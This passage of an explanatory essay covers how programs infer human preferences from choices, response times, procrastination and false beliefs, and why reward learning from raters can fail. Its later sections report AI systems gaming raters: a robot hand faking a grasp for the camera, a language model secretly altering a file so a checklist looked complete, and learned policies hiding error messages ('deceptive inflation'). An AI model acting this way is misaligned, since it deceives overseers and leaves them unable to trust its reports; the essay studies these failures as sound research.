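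| Simulated, new type of person | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar type of person | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new type of person | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Decision times helped most with new types of people. They slightly lowered accuracy for familiar types in the simulation. The gain on the food choices shows that real decision times can be informative, at least when people in a laboratory make many similar decisions in a row.

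### How a delay reverses the order

Suppose an online shop wants to know which of two products a customer likes more, and offers each one several times against buying nothing. The customer likes the scarf with strength 1 and the jacket with strength 2, and has a threshold of 1. The jacket's page includes a long table of sizes, and reading it adds 2 units of time each time before the customer starts to decide. The shop's program divides the mean choice by the mean recorded time without subtracting the reading time.

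| | True strength | Mean choice | Mean recorded time | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf, no delay | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Scarf, delay of 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.76 | 0.28 |
| Jacket, no delay | 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| Jacket, delay of 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 2.48 | 0.39 |

The program compares 1.00 for the scarf with 0.39 for the jacket and recommends the scarf, although the customer's preference for the jacket is stronger. It would have got the order right from the choices alone, since the customer picks the jacket 98 per cent of the time and the scarf 88 per cent. More data would not help, because the customer reads the size table every time.

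A much shorter delay would also push the jacket's estimate below the scarf's. Any delay over 0.48 units, the time the customer needs to decide about the jacket, is enough. Strong preferences are most affected by this error because they produce the shortest decision times, so a given delay makes up more of the total. With a delay of 2, the estimate can't exceed 0.5, however strong the preference is.

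If both pages had the size table, the estimates would be 0.28 and 0.39. Both are far too low, but the jacket still ranks higher. This explains why Li and colleagues found that their program did about as well when it divided by the total response time without subtracting non-decision time. In their model, each person's non-decision time is the same for every question. An equal delay shrinks all the estimates but keeps their order, which only an unequal delay can reverse.

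The same error can make the program underestimate how much a customer dislikes a product. Suppose the customer dislikes a lamp with strength 2 and a rug with strength 1, and skips both almost every time. If something delays the customer whenever the lamp is on screen, the program estimates a dislike of 0.39 for the lamp and 1 for the rug, and may start showing more lamps.

Sawarni and colleagues' correction does not solve this problem. It works when the predicted time is wrong but the recorded times are right. A predictor trained on delayed times learns the delay too, so the recorded and predicted times agree on average and the correction disappears. For the scarf, the estimate is again 0.28.

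They also describe a version that calculates the predicted time from the choices. There, the delay appears as a gap between recorded and predicted time, and the scarf's estimate falls to −1.63, which would mean that the customer prefers to buy nothing. They argue in an appendix that an error in the non-decision time has only a higher-order effect, meaning that a small error barely affects the estimates. That does not hold for a delay like this one, since even 0.1 units lowers the scarf's estimate by 12 or 13 per cent, depending on the version.

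Changes in how careful people are cause a different error. If someone's preference has a strength of 1, the program estimates it as 2 when they rush and their threshold falls to 0.5, and as 0.5 when they take care and their threshold rises to 2. A program that uses only choices errs in the opposite direction, because careful people choose more consistently and so seem to have stronger preferences. Combining the two estimates cancels the threshold. Li and colleagues tested an existing method that does this, but it found people's favourite options less consistently than their own method did.

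A fast choice can also come from habit. Gates and colleagues note that the tally may start closer to one threshold, for example in someone who tends to take the item on the right. Some very fast choices would then be weak evidence of what the person wants.

### Comparing times only within similar groups

One way to limit these errors is to compare response times only where they are likely to mean the same thing. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this for RLHF, where paid annotators compare pairs of answers. It first sorts the comparisons into groups, for instance one for each annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a predictor to score the answers so that the preferred answer in each comparison scores higher, and so that faster comparisons within a group have a larger gap between the two scores.

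If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, the program infers that the first preference was probably stronger, but not by how much. Doubling all of that annotator's times, or adding two seconds to each, wouldn't change the ranking, so a slow annotator or an equal delay on every comparison does no harm. The method would still rank the jacket and the scarf wrongly if they were in the same group, because only the jacket has the size table. Grouping products by page length would avoid that mistake, but whoever sets up the groups has to know what causes the delays.

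Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices by groups that worked at different speeds. It matched the accuracy of the standard method, which uses only choices, with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Another method, which converted response times directly into preference strengths without allowing for differences in speed, did worse than the standard method. Ignoring response times therefore worked better here than modelling them wrongly.

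Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations for each comparison. The times did not provide a useful signal of preference strength, even after they grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length.

Kaufmann and colleagues think the annotation task may be responsible. Besides choosing an answer, the crowdworkers had to state how strong their preference was, rate the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their judgements. The recorded time covers all of this, so an annotator with a strong preference might appear to hesitate because they wrote a long justification. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test this explanation and suggest trying datasets with simpler tasks.

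The same ranking method worked better when it used agreement between annotators instead of response time. If all four annotators preferred the same answer, the program treated the preference as stronger than if they were divided. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of how well such programs rate new kinds of answers, by 3.0 percentage points over the standard method. Using agreement also matched the standard method's final score with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. Using the annotators' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

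Agreement between annotators may have worked where response time failed because it does not depend on how long anyone spends on the form. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each comparison, while recording time takes no extra work. Agreement also differs slightly from strength of preference. If four annotators each find one answer marginally better, they agree completely, and the program will infer a strong preference that none of them has.

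## Postponed work read as unwanted, and tedious work read as enjoyed

Someone who keeps postponing a task for days can look as if they don't want to do it, but they may care about the task and give today's effort too much weight. An observer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a person who does tedious work every day enjoys it, when they may be working towards something the observer hasn't seen. Both mistakes come from a wrong model of how people weigh the present against the future.

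### Nine days to finish a paper

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that tries to infer how much Alice wants to finish a paper. She has nine days. Each day she either works, which has a utility of -1 for her, or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward, minus a tiny amount for each day she delayed. The program is given the utility of working and has to infer the size of the reward. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

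They ran this inference with two behavioural models. The first, "Optimal", assumes that Alice makes the best choice each day apart from some random noise. The second, "Possibly Discounting", also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate costs extra weight. Both models estimate the amount of noise from Alice's behaviour, and the second also estimates how strongly she discounts.

When Alice relaxes on the first day, the Optimal model already lowers its estimate of the reward. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, meaning that the reward isn't worth the work to her. When she finishes on the ninth day, its estimate of the reward jumps back to roughly where it started. The Possibly Discounting model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

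The Optimal model attributes Alice's behavior to noise because, under its assumptions, no careful person would work on the ninth day. If the reward is worth the effort, the best day to work is the first, since each delay carries a small penalty, and if it isn't, the best choice is never to work. Only someone who chooses almost at random would wait eight times and then work. Because random choices reveal very little about what a person wants, the program learns almost nothing about the reward from watching Alice finish the paper.

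Modeling people's systematic errors as random noise also works poorly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. An observer who attributes this to random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. People who know that students usually underestimate how long a paper takes will choose the first explanation.

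### How hyperbolic discounting makes Alice wait

Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome that is d days away counts for only part of its full value:

weight = 1 / (1 + k × d)

The discount constant k sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose that k is 1 for Alice, that the work costs 1, and that a reward of 12 arrives 10 days after she does it. On any given day, her two nearest options look like this:

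working today = −1 + 12/11 ≈ 0.09

working tomorrow = −1/2 + 12/12 = 0.5

Waiting a day makes the work seem half as burdensome to her but lowers the value of the reward only from 1.09 to 1, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison. On the first day, she thinks it best to work on the fourth. On the fourth she prefers the seventh, and on the seventh she prefers the ninth. On the ninth day she can't postpone any longer, and she works because 0.09 is better than nothing.

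The reward is twelve times the cost, but an observer who assumes that Alice doesn't discount the future will infer from her first day of waiting that the reward is worth less than 1. If the reward were 10, working today would look worth −0.09 to her and working tomorrow 0.33, so each day she would plan to work the next day, and she would miss the deadline. Her behaviour would then be even more misleading, because it would exactly match that of someone with no interest in the paper.

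The standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is exponential discounting, where an outcome's weight falls by the same proportion with each day of delay. Postponing Alice's plan by a day would then shrink the weight of the effort and the reward equally, so if the plan was worth doing tomorrow, doing it today would be worth more. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes people change their plans merely because time has passed.

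### Inferring the bias together with the preference

An observer who doesn't know how strongly someone discounts can try to infer this along with what the person wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that does this by considering many possible people, who differ in their preferences, their beliefs, how noisy their choices are and how they discount. Some don't discount at all. Others are naive, which means they discount hyperbolically but expect to stick to their plans, and others are sophisticated and foresee their own changes of mind. The program then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each of these possible people is, given what the observed person did.

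The examples take place in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One person takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This would be an odd choice if they had wanted doughnuts all along, because the other branch was closer to where they started. The program concludes that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If they are naive, they must prefer the café, since they headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when they pass the shop. Another person avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated person might.

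Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by the same person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The program estimated a 59 per cent chance that the person prefers the café. A version that did not allow for changes of plan inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is compatible with an even split, but it is far from the result that counting visits would give. In another experiment, 120 people first saw earlier trips suggesting that the person liked the café, and learned that the person knew the area. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation of the next trip. Another 71 people, who had none of this background and wrote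 their own explanations, more often suggested that the person held a false belief or simply preferred the place where they ended up. The program ranked the explanations in much the same way.

These experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct. The person walking around the town was invented, so there was no real preference to check the answers against. People can also misjudge one another in the same way, as they do with slow replies. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

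### Gym contracts and gym visits

The contracts gym members choose and how often they go seem to reveal different preferences. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee of $70 to $85, pay for a year in advance, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. A monthly contract at full price therefore made sense only for someone who went at least seven times a month.

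The 866 members who chose a monthly contract without a subsidy visited the gym an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Over their whole membership, monthly members spent an average of $1,423, about $614 more than the passes would have cost.

An observer who saw only gym members' contracts would conclude that they want to exercise often. DellaVigna and Malmendier say that without the attendance records, they would have concluded that monthly members go at least twice a week. If the observer saw only the visits instead, they would infer a much weaker wish to exercise. Another visit costs no money once a member has paid the monthly fee, so the observer would take each day at home as a sign that exercise isn't worth the effort to that member.

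Hyperbolic discounting can explain why people join a gym and then skip visits. When they sign up, the effort and the benefits are both in the future, and exercise looks worthwhile. On the day of a visit, the effort is immediate but the benefits are still some way off, so exercise can look less worthwhile. People may also fail to foresee this change. Gym-goers interviewed in a shopping mall expected to go 9.5 times the following month, while members of the three clubs studied went 4.17 times a month on average. These were different people, so the comparison is indirect.

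Members were also slow to cancel. On average, a monthly member's contract ran for 2.31 full months after the last visit, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long people would put off this small chore if they gave everything in the future 70 per cent of its normal weight. People who wrongly expected to be more patient tomorrow would delay for about two months, as the members did, while people who knew they would be just as impatient would delay for less than 15 days. The members who paid the most per visit also tended to wait longest before cancelling, which suggests a common cause.

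Other explanations fit some of the evidence. Forgetting could explain the late cancellations but not the choice of an expensive contract. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings but not the high forecasts in the shopping mall. People may also have overestimated how efficiently they would fit in their visits rather than how much self-control they would have, an explanation DellaVigna and Malmendier consider equally good.

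Even if self-control is the right explanation, the records can't show which choice better reflects what members want. Someone who trusts plans made calmly in advance will think the contract does, but someone else could reply that people know best what exercise is like on the day they have to do it.

### Ninety-nine dull days

In Steinhardt and Evans's example of 99 days of boring work for a goal on day 100, a program that treats the work as enjoyable makes the opposite mistake. Suppose each day of work has a value of −1 to the person and the goal has a value of 200. The person gains 101 overall, but a program that does not account for the goal has to give the work itself a positive value, when its true value is negative.

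If a shortcut to the goal appears, the program will predict that the person carries on with the dull work, when they will actually take the shortcut. A program meant to help would do more harm, because it might find the person extra dull work and not mention the shortcut.

The available data make this error more likely. Internet companies mostly have snapshots of many people rather than long records of a few, and a snapshot from day 40 shows only the work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. This could help, but the designer would first have to know which predictions those are.

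### A small confusion of means with ends

A program can go badly wrong even if it only partly mistakes means for ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start with someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if this person enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if they dislike vegetables and eat them for their health.

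The reward of a situation is what a person gets from being in it, while its value also counts what it leads to. Eating disliked vegetables has a negative reward but may have a high value. A learned reward function conflates the two if it includes some of what a situation leads to in that situation's reward.

The main example has three situations, which might represent waiting, work and a payoff. Waiting has a reward of 0, and it usually takes many steps before a chance to work comes up. Work has a reward of −1. From there, the program can either stay at work or move on to the payoff, which has a large reward but after which the program goes straight back to waiting.

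Suppose waiting lasts 100 steps on average and the payoff is 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives work a reward of 5, a twentieth of the payoff. The table shows the average reward per step.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go round the full cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 |
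| Stay at work forever | −1 | 5 |

A program that maximises the learned reward will stay at work forever and never collect the payoff, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. With these numbers, this happens even when the learned reward function is 97 per cent reward and only 3 per cent value. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the payoff is large enough and the wait long enough.

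Programs can mistake value for reward because of how they usually learn from human comparisons. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, but people also prefer clips that end closer to the goal. Marklund and colleagues proved that a program with unlimited data will learn the value in place of the reward if each clip is one step long, the two clips being compared start from the same situation, and the clips together link all the situations. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

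In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a program trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward was high when the program moved up the ladder, and the program could keep collecting reward there without finishing the level.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A program that learns to reward these short exercises could repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would need no more exercises and so provide no more reward.

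The proof about small amounts of confusion applies only to the example with three situations. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever a program can rarely return to the real goal but can easily repeat an unrewarding step on the way to it. They acknowledge that reward functions learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Whether a richer model solves the problem

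The observer can avoid some of these errors with a better model of behaviour, one that includes hyperbolic discounting for Alice and the distant goal for the person with 99 dull days. For comparisons of clips, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model that adds the anticipated value of a clip's final situation to the rewards within the clip, and learns both from people's choices. Even with models like this, a person's behaviour may not contain enough information to identify what they want.

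Alice's behaviour, for example, has at least three explanations. She may care about the paper but give too much weight to today's effort. She may dislike the whole project and finish only to avoid trouble. Or the work may be harder on some days than others, and she may sensibly have waited for an easy day that never came. A reminder might help in the first case, while in the second she might prefer help getting out of the project.

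Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity can remain even when the observer knows exactly how a person discounts. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. If k is 1, the plan looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so a naive person joins. After joining, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, just like someone with no interest in exercise.

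The table compares these rewards with a second set that would lead to the same behaviour. The totals at the bottom are for a person who doesn't discount.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 19 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| **Total for never joining** | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for joining and going home** | −1 | −21 |
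| **Total for joining and exercising** | 13 | −7 |

The second set makes joining better by 20 and both options after joining worse by 40. Those options are one step away when someone is deciding whether to join, so the loss of 40 looks like only 20, and the extra 20 for joining cancels it out. A naive person with k = 1 would therefore make each choice with the same probability under either set, and so would a sophisticated one. But without discounting, the best plan is to join and exercise under the first set and never to join under the second.

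Skalse and Abate proved that alternatives like this exist for every reward function in almost every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. More data can't rule them out. The ambiguity is harmless if a program only has to predict what the person will do, but it could mislead a program meant to help them follow a more patient plan.

An observer also has to find out whether the person discounts hyperbolically at all. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) examines what the timing of a task reveals when its inconvenience varies unpredictably from day to day. It compares two people who have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is consistent over time, while the other gives all future outcomes 80 per cent of their normal weight. If the inconvenience of paying differs slightly between them, the two are almost equally likely to pay on any given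 day. Both have about a 73 per cent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already, so waiting until the deadline is poor evidence of procrastination.

They also proved a general result for people who foresee their impatience either completely or not at all. If the chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline approaches, some pattern of varying costs will explain the data, however impatient the person is.

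An observer who assumes the wrong distribution of payoffs can mistake a patient person for an impatient one. In one example, the person is perfectly consistent, and the observer knows the average and spread of the daily payoffs from doing the task but not the shape of their distribution. If the observer assumes the correct shape, they estimate that the person gives the future its full weight. The estimate falls to 82 per cent if they assume a normal distribution, and to 56 or 57 per cent if they assume an extreme-value distribution, which researchers often choose because it simplifies the calculations. With the extreme-value distribution, the observer wrongly concludes that the person seriously lacks self-control.

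Several deadlines don't help much either. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulated a task with deadlines after 20, 40 and 60 days and a further penalty for missing each one. After they adjusted the costs, an impatient person again behaved almost exactly like a patient one. People may also forget the task, which can leave patterns that the other explanations don't, but Heffetz and colleagues doubt that real data would be good enough to detect them.

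Other kinds of behaviour can be more informative. A person who takes a long detour around a doughnut shop, or asks for an earlier deadline, gives some evidence that they want to resist temptation, but only people who foresee their own impatience have a reason to do such things. Heidhues and Strack also considered an observer who learns each day how much a person would pay to avoid the task. In one example with people who foresee their impatience, five days of this data revealed almost nothing about how impatient they were. Twenty days gave a precise estimate, provided the observer already knew how much the person discounts over the long run.

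## A mistaken belief read as a preference

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a woman who wants coffee walks to a café and finds that it has already closed. She was wrong about the opening hours, whereas the people with late papers and unused gym contracts may have been putting things off or giving in to temptation. An observer who assumes that she knew the hours will conclude that she wanted a walk rather than coffee.

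### The closed café in numbers

Suppose the observer starts out 70 per cent sure that she wants coffee and gives the other 30 per cent to a walk. Someone out for a walk takes this route half the time. Someone who wants coffee goes to the café 90 per cent of the time if she doesn't know it is closed, and 5 per cent of the time if she does, perhaps to check the sign. An observer who assumes that she knows will calculate:

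P(coffee | she goes there) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.035 / 0.185 ≈ 19%

A second observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she doesn't know. For this observer, the chance that she would go there if she wanted coffee is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so:

P(coffee | she goes there) = (0.7 × 0.73) / (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.511 / 0.661 ≈ 77%

The same walk makes the first observer much less confident that she wanted coffee and the second slightly more confident. The threshold is a 53 per cent chance that she doesn't know. Above that, someone who wants coffee is more likely to take this route than someone out for a walk.

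Her actions a week later can help, because by then she has read the sign and both observers can be sure she knows. The table is based on the assumption that she still wants the same thing.

| Probability that she wants coffee | Assumes she knew | Thinks she probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first walk | 70% | 70% |
| After the first walk | 19% | 77% |
| She stays away the next week | 31% | 87% |
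| She goes again the next week | 2% | 25% |

If she stays away, both observers raise their estimates that she wanted coffee, but the first observer's estimate was so low that a walk still seems more likely. If she goes again, the second observer also concludes that she probably likes the walk. An observer who kept assuming that she didn't know would make the opposite mistake and grow more confident with every visit that she wanted coffee.

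An observer can also underestimate what someone knows. If the owner has promised to let her in after closing time, her trip is sensible, but it looks odd to anyone who hasn't heard about the promise. Often several beliefs fit the same action. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may wrongly believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences.

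### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The second observer was also learning what the woman believed. After her first walk, the chance that she hadn't known about the closing time rises from 80 to 94 per cent. This is joint inference, which Evans and colleagues' program also used when it estimated discounting and preferences together. Here the observer applies Bayes' rule to combinations of a belief and a desire:

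P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

In the café example, the observer ends up assigning a 76 per cent probability to wanting coffee without knowing, 1 per cent to wanting coffee and knowing, 18 per cent to wanting a walk without knowing, and 5 per cent to wanting a walk and knowing. The first two add up to the 77 per cent for coffee.

Different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes Harold, who crosses the campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open. He may also have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway, an explanation that would be more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may know the library is closed and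 have come to use the drop box.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way by showing 16 people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. They tended to conclude that he liked Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared.

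An observer who assumes the student knows where every truck is can't reach this conclusion. Such a student would have gone straight to the Korean truck, so the observer has to treat the detour as noise. Baker and colleagues made the same assumption of full knowledge in their earlier model of figures moving through a maze, where it was reasonable because every goal was in view.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) is a larger analysis of food-truck animations. It has the same design and number of participants as the 2011 study, so the two may share data. The table gives the correlations between people's ratings and several models' outputs.

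| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inference | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs the student nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple movement cues | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Ignoring beliefs made the full-knowledge model worse at predicting both what people think the student wants and what they think he believes. But a set of simple cues, such as which truck he moves towards, predicted the belief ratings about as well as joint inference. The cues did worst at predicting the desire ratings, even though they had the advantage of ten separate weights that the researchers fitted to the participants' answers.

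The cues did less well when participants had to work out what someone else had seen. In a second experiment in the 2017 study, the carts were hidden from participants but not from the person looking for lunch, and participants had to infer each cart's location from the person's route. Joint inference correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the full-knowledge model and 0.61 for the cues, which now needed 48 weights.

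These fits slightly overstate how well the model predicts people's ratings. The 2017 analysis of the first experiment left out five animations in which no combination of beliefs and desires could justify the student's route, and these had produced most of the largest errors in 2011. The high correlation for desires also comes mainly from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within each type, the model's predictions for desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

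The display in the first experiment also helped participants by shading the parts of the campus the student couldn't see, so they knew when he might be mistaken. An ordinary observer watching the woman walk to the café can't tell whether she has checked the opening hours.

### People who forget what they knew

A person can have a false belief about something they once knew. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who has misplaced their phone and looks for it in places that make no sense to anyone who saw where they left it. The search is reasonable given what the person remembers.

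In the model, a person keeps a record of what they have seen and done, and parts of that record become corrupted over time. The person uses Bayes' rule to infer what is probably true from the corrupted record, then usually chooses the best action given that belief. When a memory changes, everything the person had inferred from it changes too, so the model has to recalculate the belief from the whole remembered history.

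To infer a person's goals from their actions using this model, an observer has to estimate how forgetful the person is and what they currently believe. Zhu and colleagues' program lists possible levels of forgetfulness and, for each level, many versions of what the person might now remember. After each action, it gives more weight to the versions that made the action likely.

In a test, simulated people in a T-shaped maze had to look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to the matching arm. The program accurately estimated each person's forgetfulness from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use this estimate to decide whether someone needs a small reminder or direct advice about where to go.

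The program is given the person's goal rather than having to infer it, along with the layout of the maze, what the person saw and the general form their forgetting takes. If someone walks into the left arm when the object matches the right one, the program can attribute this to memory. Without the goal, a preference for the left arm could also explain the choice, which is the same problem as at the café. Real forgetting may also be too uneven for such a simple model. Steinhardt and Evans note that people forget some strings of characters and not others.

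### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

In RLHF, the program infers what people want from a rater's choices between two outputs, and the rater can also be wrong about the facts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system that learned from people's choices between short video clips. About 900 choices taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it.

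The raters wanted the robot to grasp the object and believed it had. The program assumed they knew what had happened in the clip, so it treated their approval as approval of what the hand had really done. The full-knowledge observer made the same error about the walk to the café.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 to the raters and anything else is worth 0. From the camera's position, a real grasp looks the same as a hand held in front of the object, and raters think such a clip shows a real grasp 90 per cent of the time. The program then learns a reward of 0.9 for both. If a real attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a miss is obvious, trying to grasp gets an average learned reward of 0.54, while holding the hand in front of the object always gets 0.9. The program will therefore hold the hand in front of the object, which is worth 0 to the raters, instead of trying to grasp it, which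 is worth an average of 0.6.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the error and knew what raters needed to see. A similar fix would be harder to make for a program that works through thousands of lines of logs or code. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. It also cites work in which language models misled human evaluators who had little time or expertise.

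### Learning what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what a program does. They assume the program sees everything. The rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what might have happened, and calculates how good that would be on average. The rater then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less consistent than this model, but expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad.

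They proved that if the same events always produce the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited data learns how good each course of events looks to the rater. A program trained on this reward will do whatever looks best. If that is not what is truly best, the program must show at least one of two faults when compared with an ideal one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the program leads the rater to overestimate it more, and looks better as a result.
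- Overjustification means that the program leads the rater to underestimate it less, but does worse in reality. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Neither definition requires the program to intend to deceive anyone.

In the main example, a program can install CUDA, a software package, and a rater reads the log. The program can install it normally, install it with a command that hides error messages, or not try. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the program hid a failure or never tried.

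Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the rater, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0. In the first case below, the installation works half the time, and a fairly trusting rater thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure. In the second, the installation works one time in ten, and a suspicious rater thinks that chance is 90 per cent.

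| | True value, trusting rater | How it looks | True value, suspicious rater | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Don't try | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |

With the trusting rater, the program learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater would see not trying as a cover-up, so the program makes an open attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification. The program made the same two choices in Lang and colleagues' simulations of this task. Making raters more suspicious can therefore change the kind of error, but it doesn't remove the error.

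If the rater knew exactly how the program tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, the two kinds of value would agree on average. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

A program that knows how the rater forms beliefs can infer what the rater values, as the second observer did for the woman at the café. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the rater's beliefs, such a program can work out these values except for differences that cancel out in every belief the rater might hold. They call these differences the ambiguity.

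The installation task has such an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, valuing both at 6 leads to the same choices as valuing an open success at 0 and one with errors hidden at 12. The second set of values would encourage the program to hide errors, and no amount of feedback on these logs could rule it out.

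Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of the CUDA task and two of another, in which a program installs the NumPy package and can produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Standard RLHF didn't find the best course of action in any of the four. The corrected version succeeded in both NumPy cases, which have no ambiguity. In the CUDA task, it still hid errors from the more trusting rater. It found the right answer with the suspicious rater, but Lang and colleagues consider this luck, since the feedback didn't determine the answer. They also constructed an example in which values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than doing what looks good.

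The model of the rater's beliefs doesn't always need to be exact. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred values. How small depends on the task, and the guarantee is weaker when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between different outcomes. Lang and colleagues also doubt that anyone forms a belief about every detail of a complex environment.

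### Beliefs about a few features

Lang and Forré replace full beliefs about events with beliefs about a few features that matter to the rater. They assume that the value of an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. The rater scores an output by the features they think it has, which may differ from the ones it has. If the program has both the scores and the features the rater thinks each output has, it can work out the rater's preferences by solving linear equations.

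Suppose a rater scoring pieces of code misses a security flaw in a valid piece and gives the code 1 point. A standard program would learn that such code is acceptable. A program that accounts for the rater's mistake learns that valid code is worth 1 point but learns nothing about flaws. If the rater misses every flaw, a reward function that favours flaws fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them.

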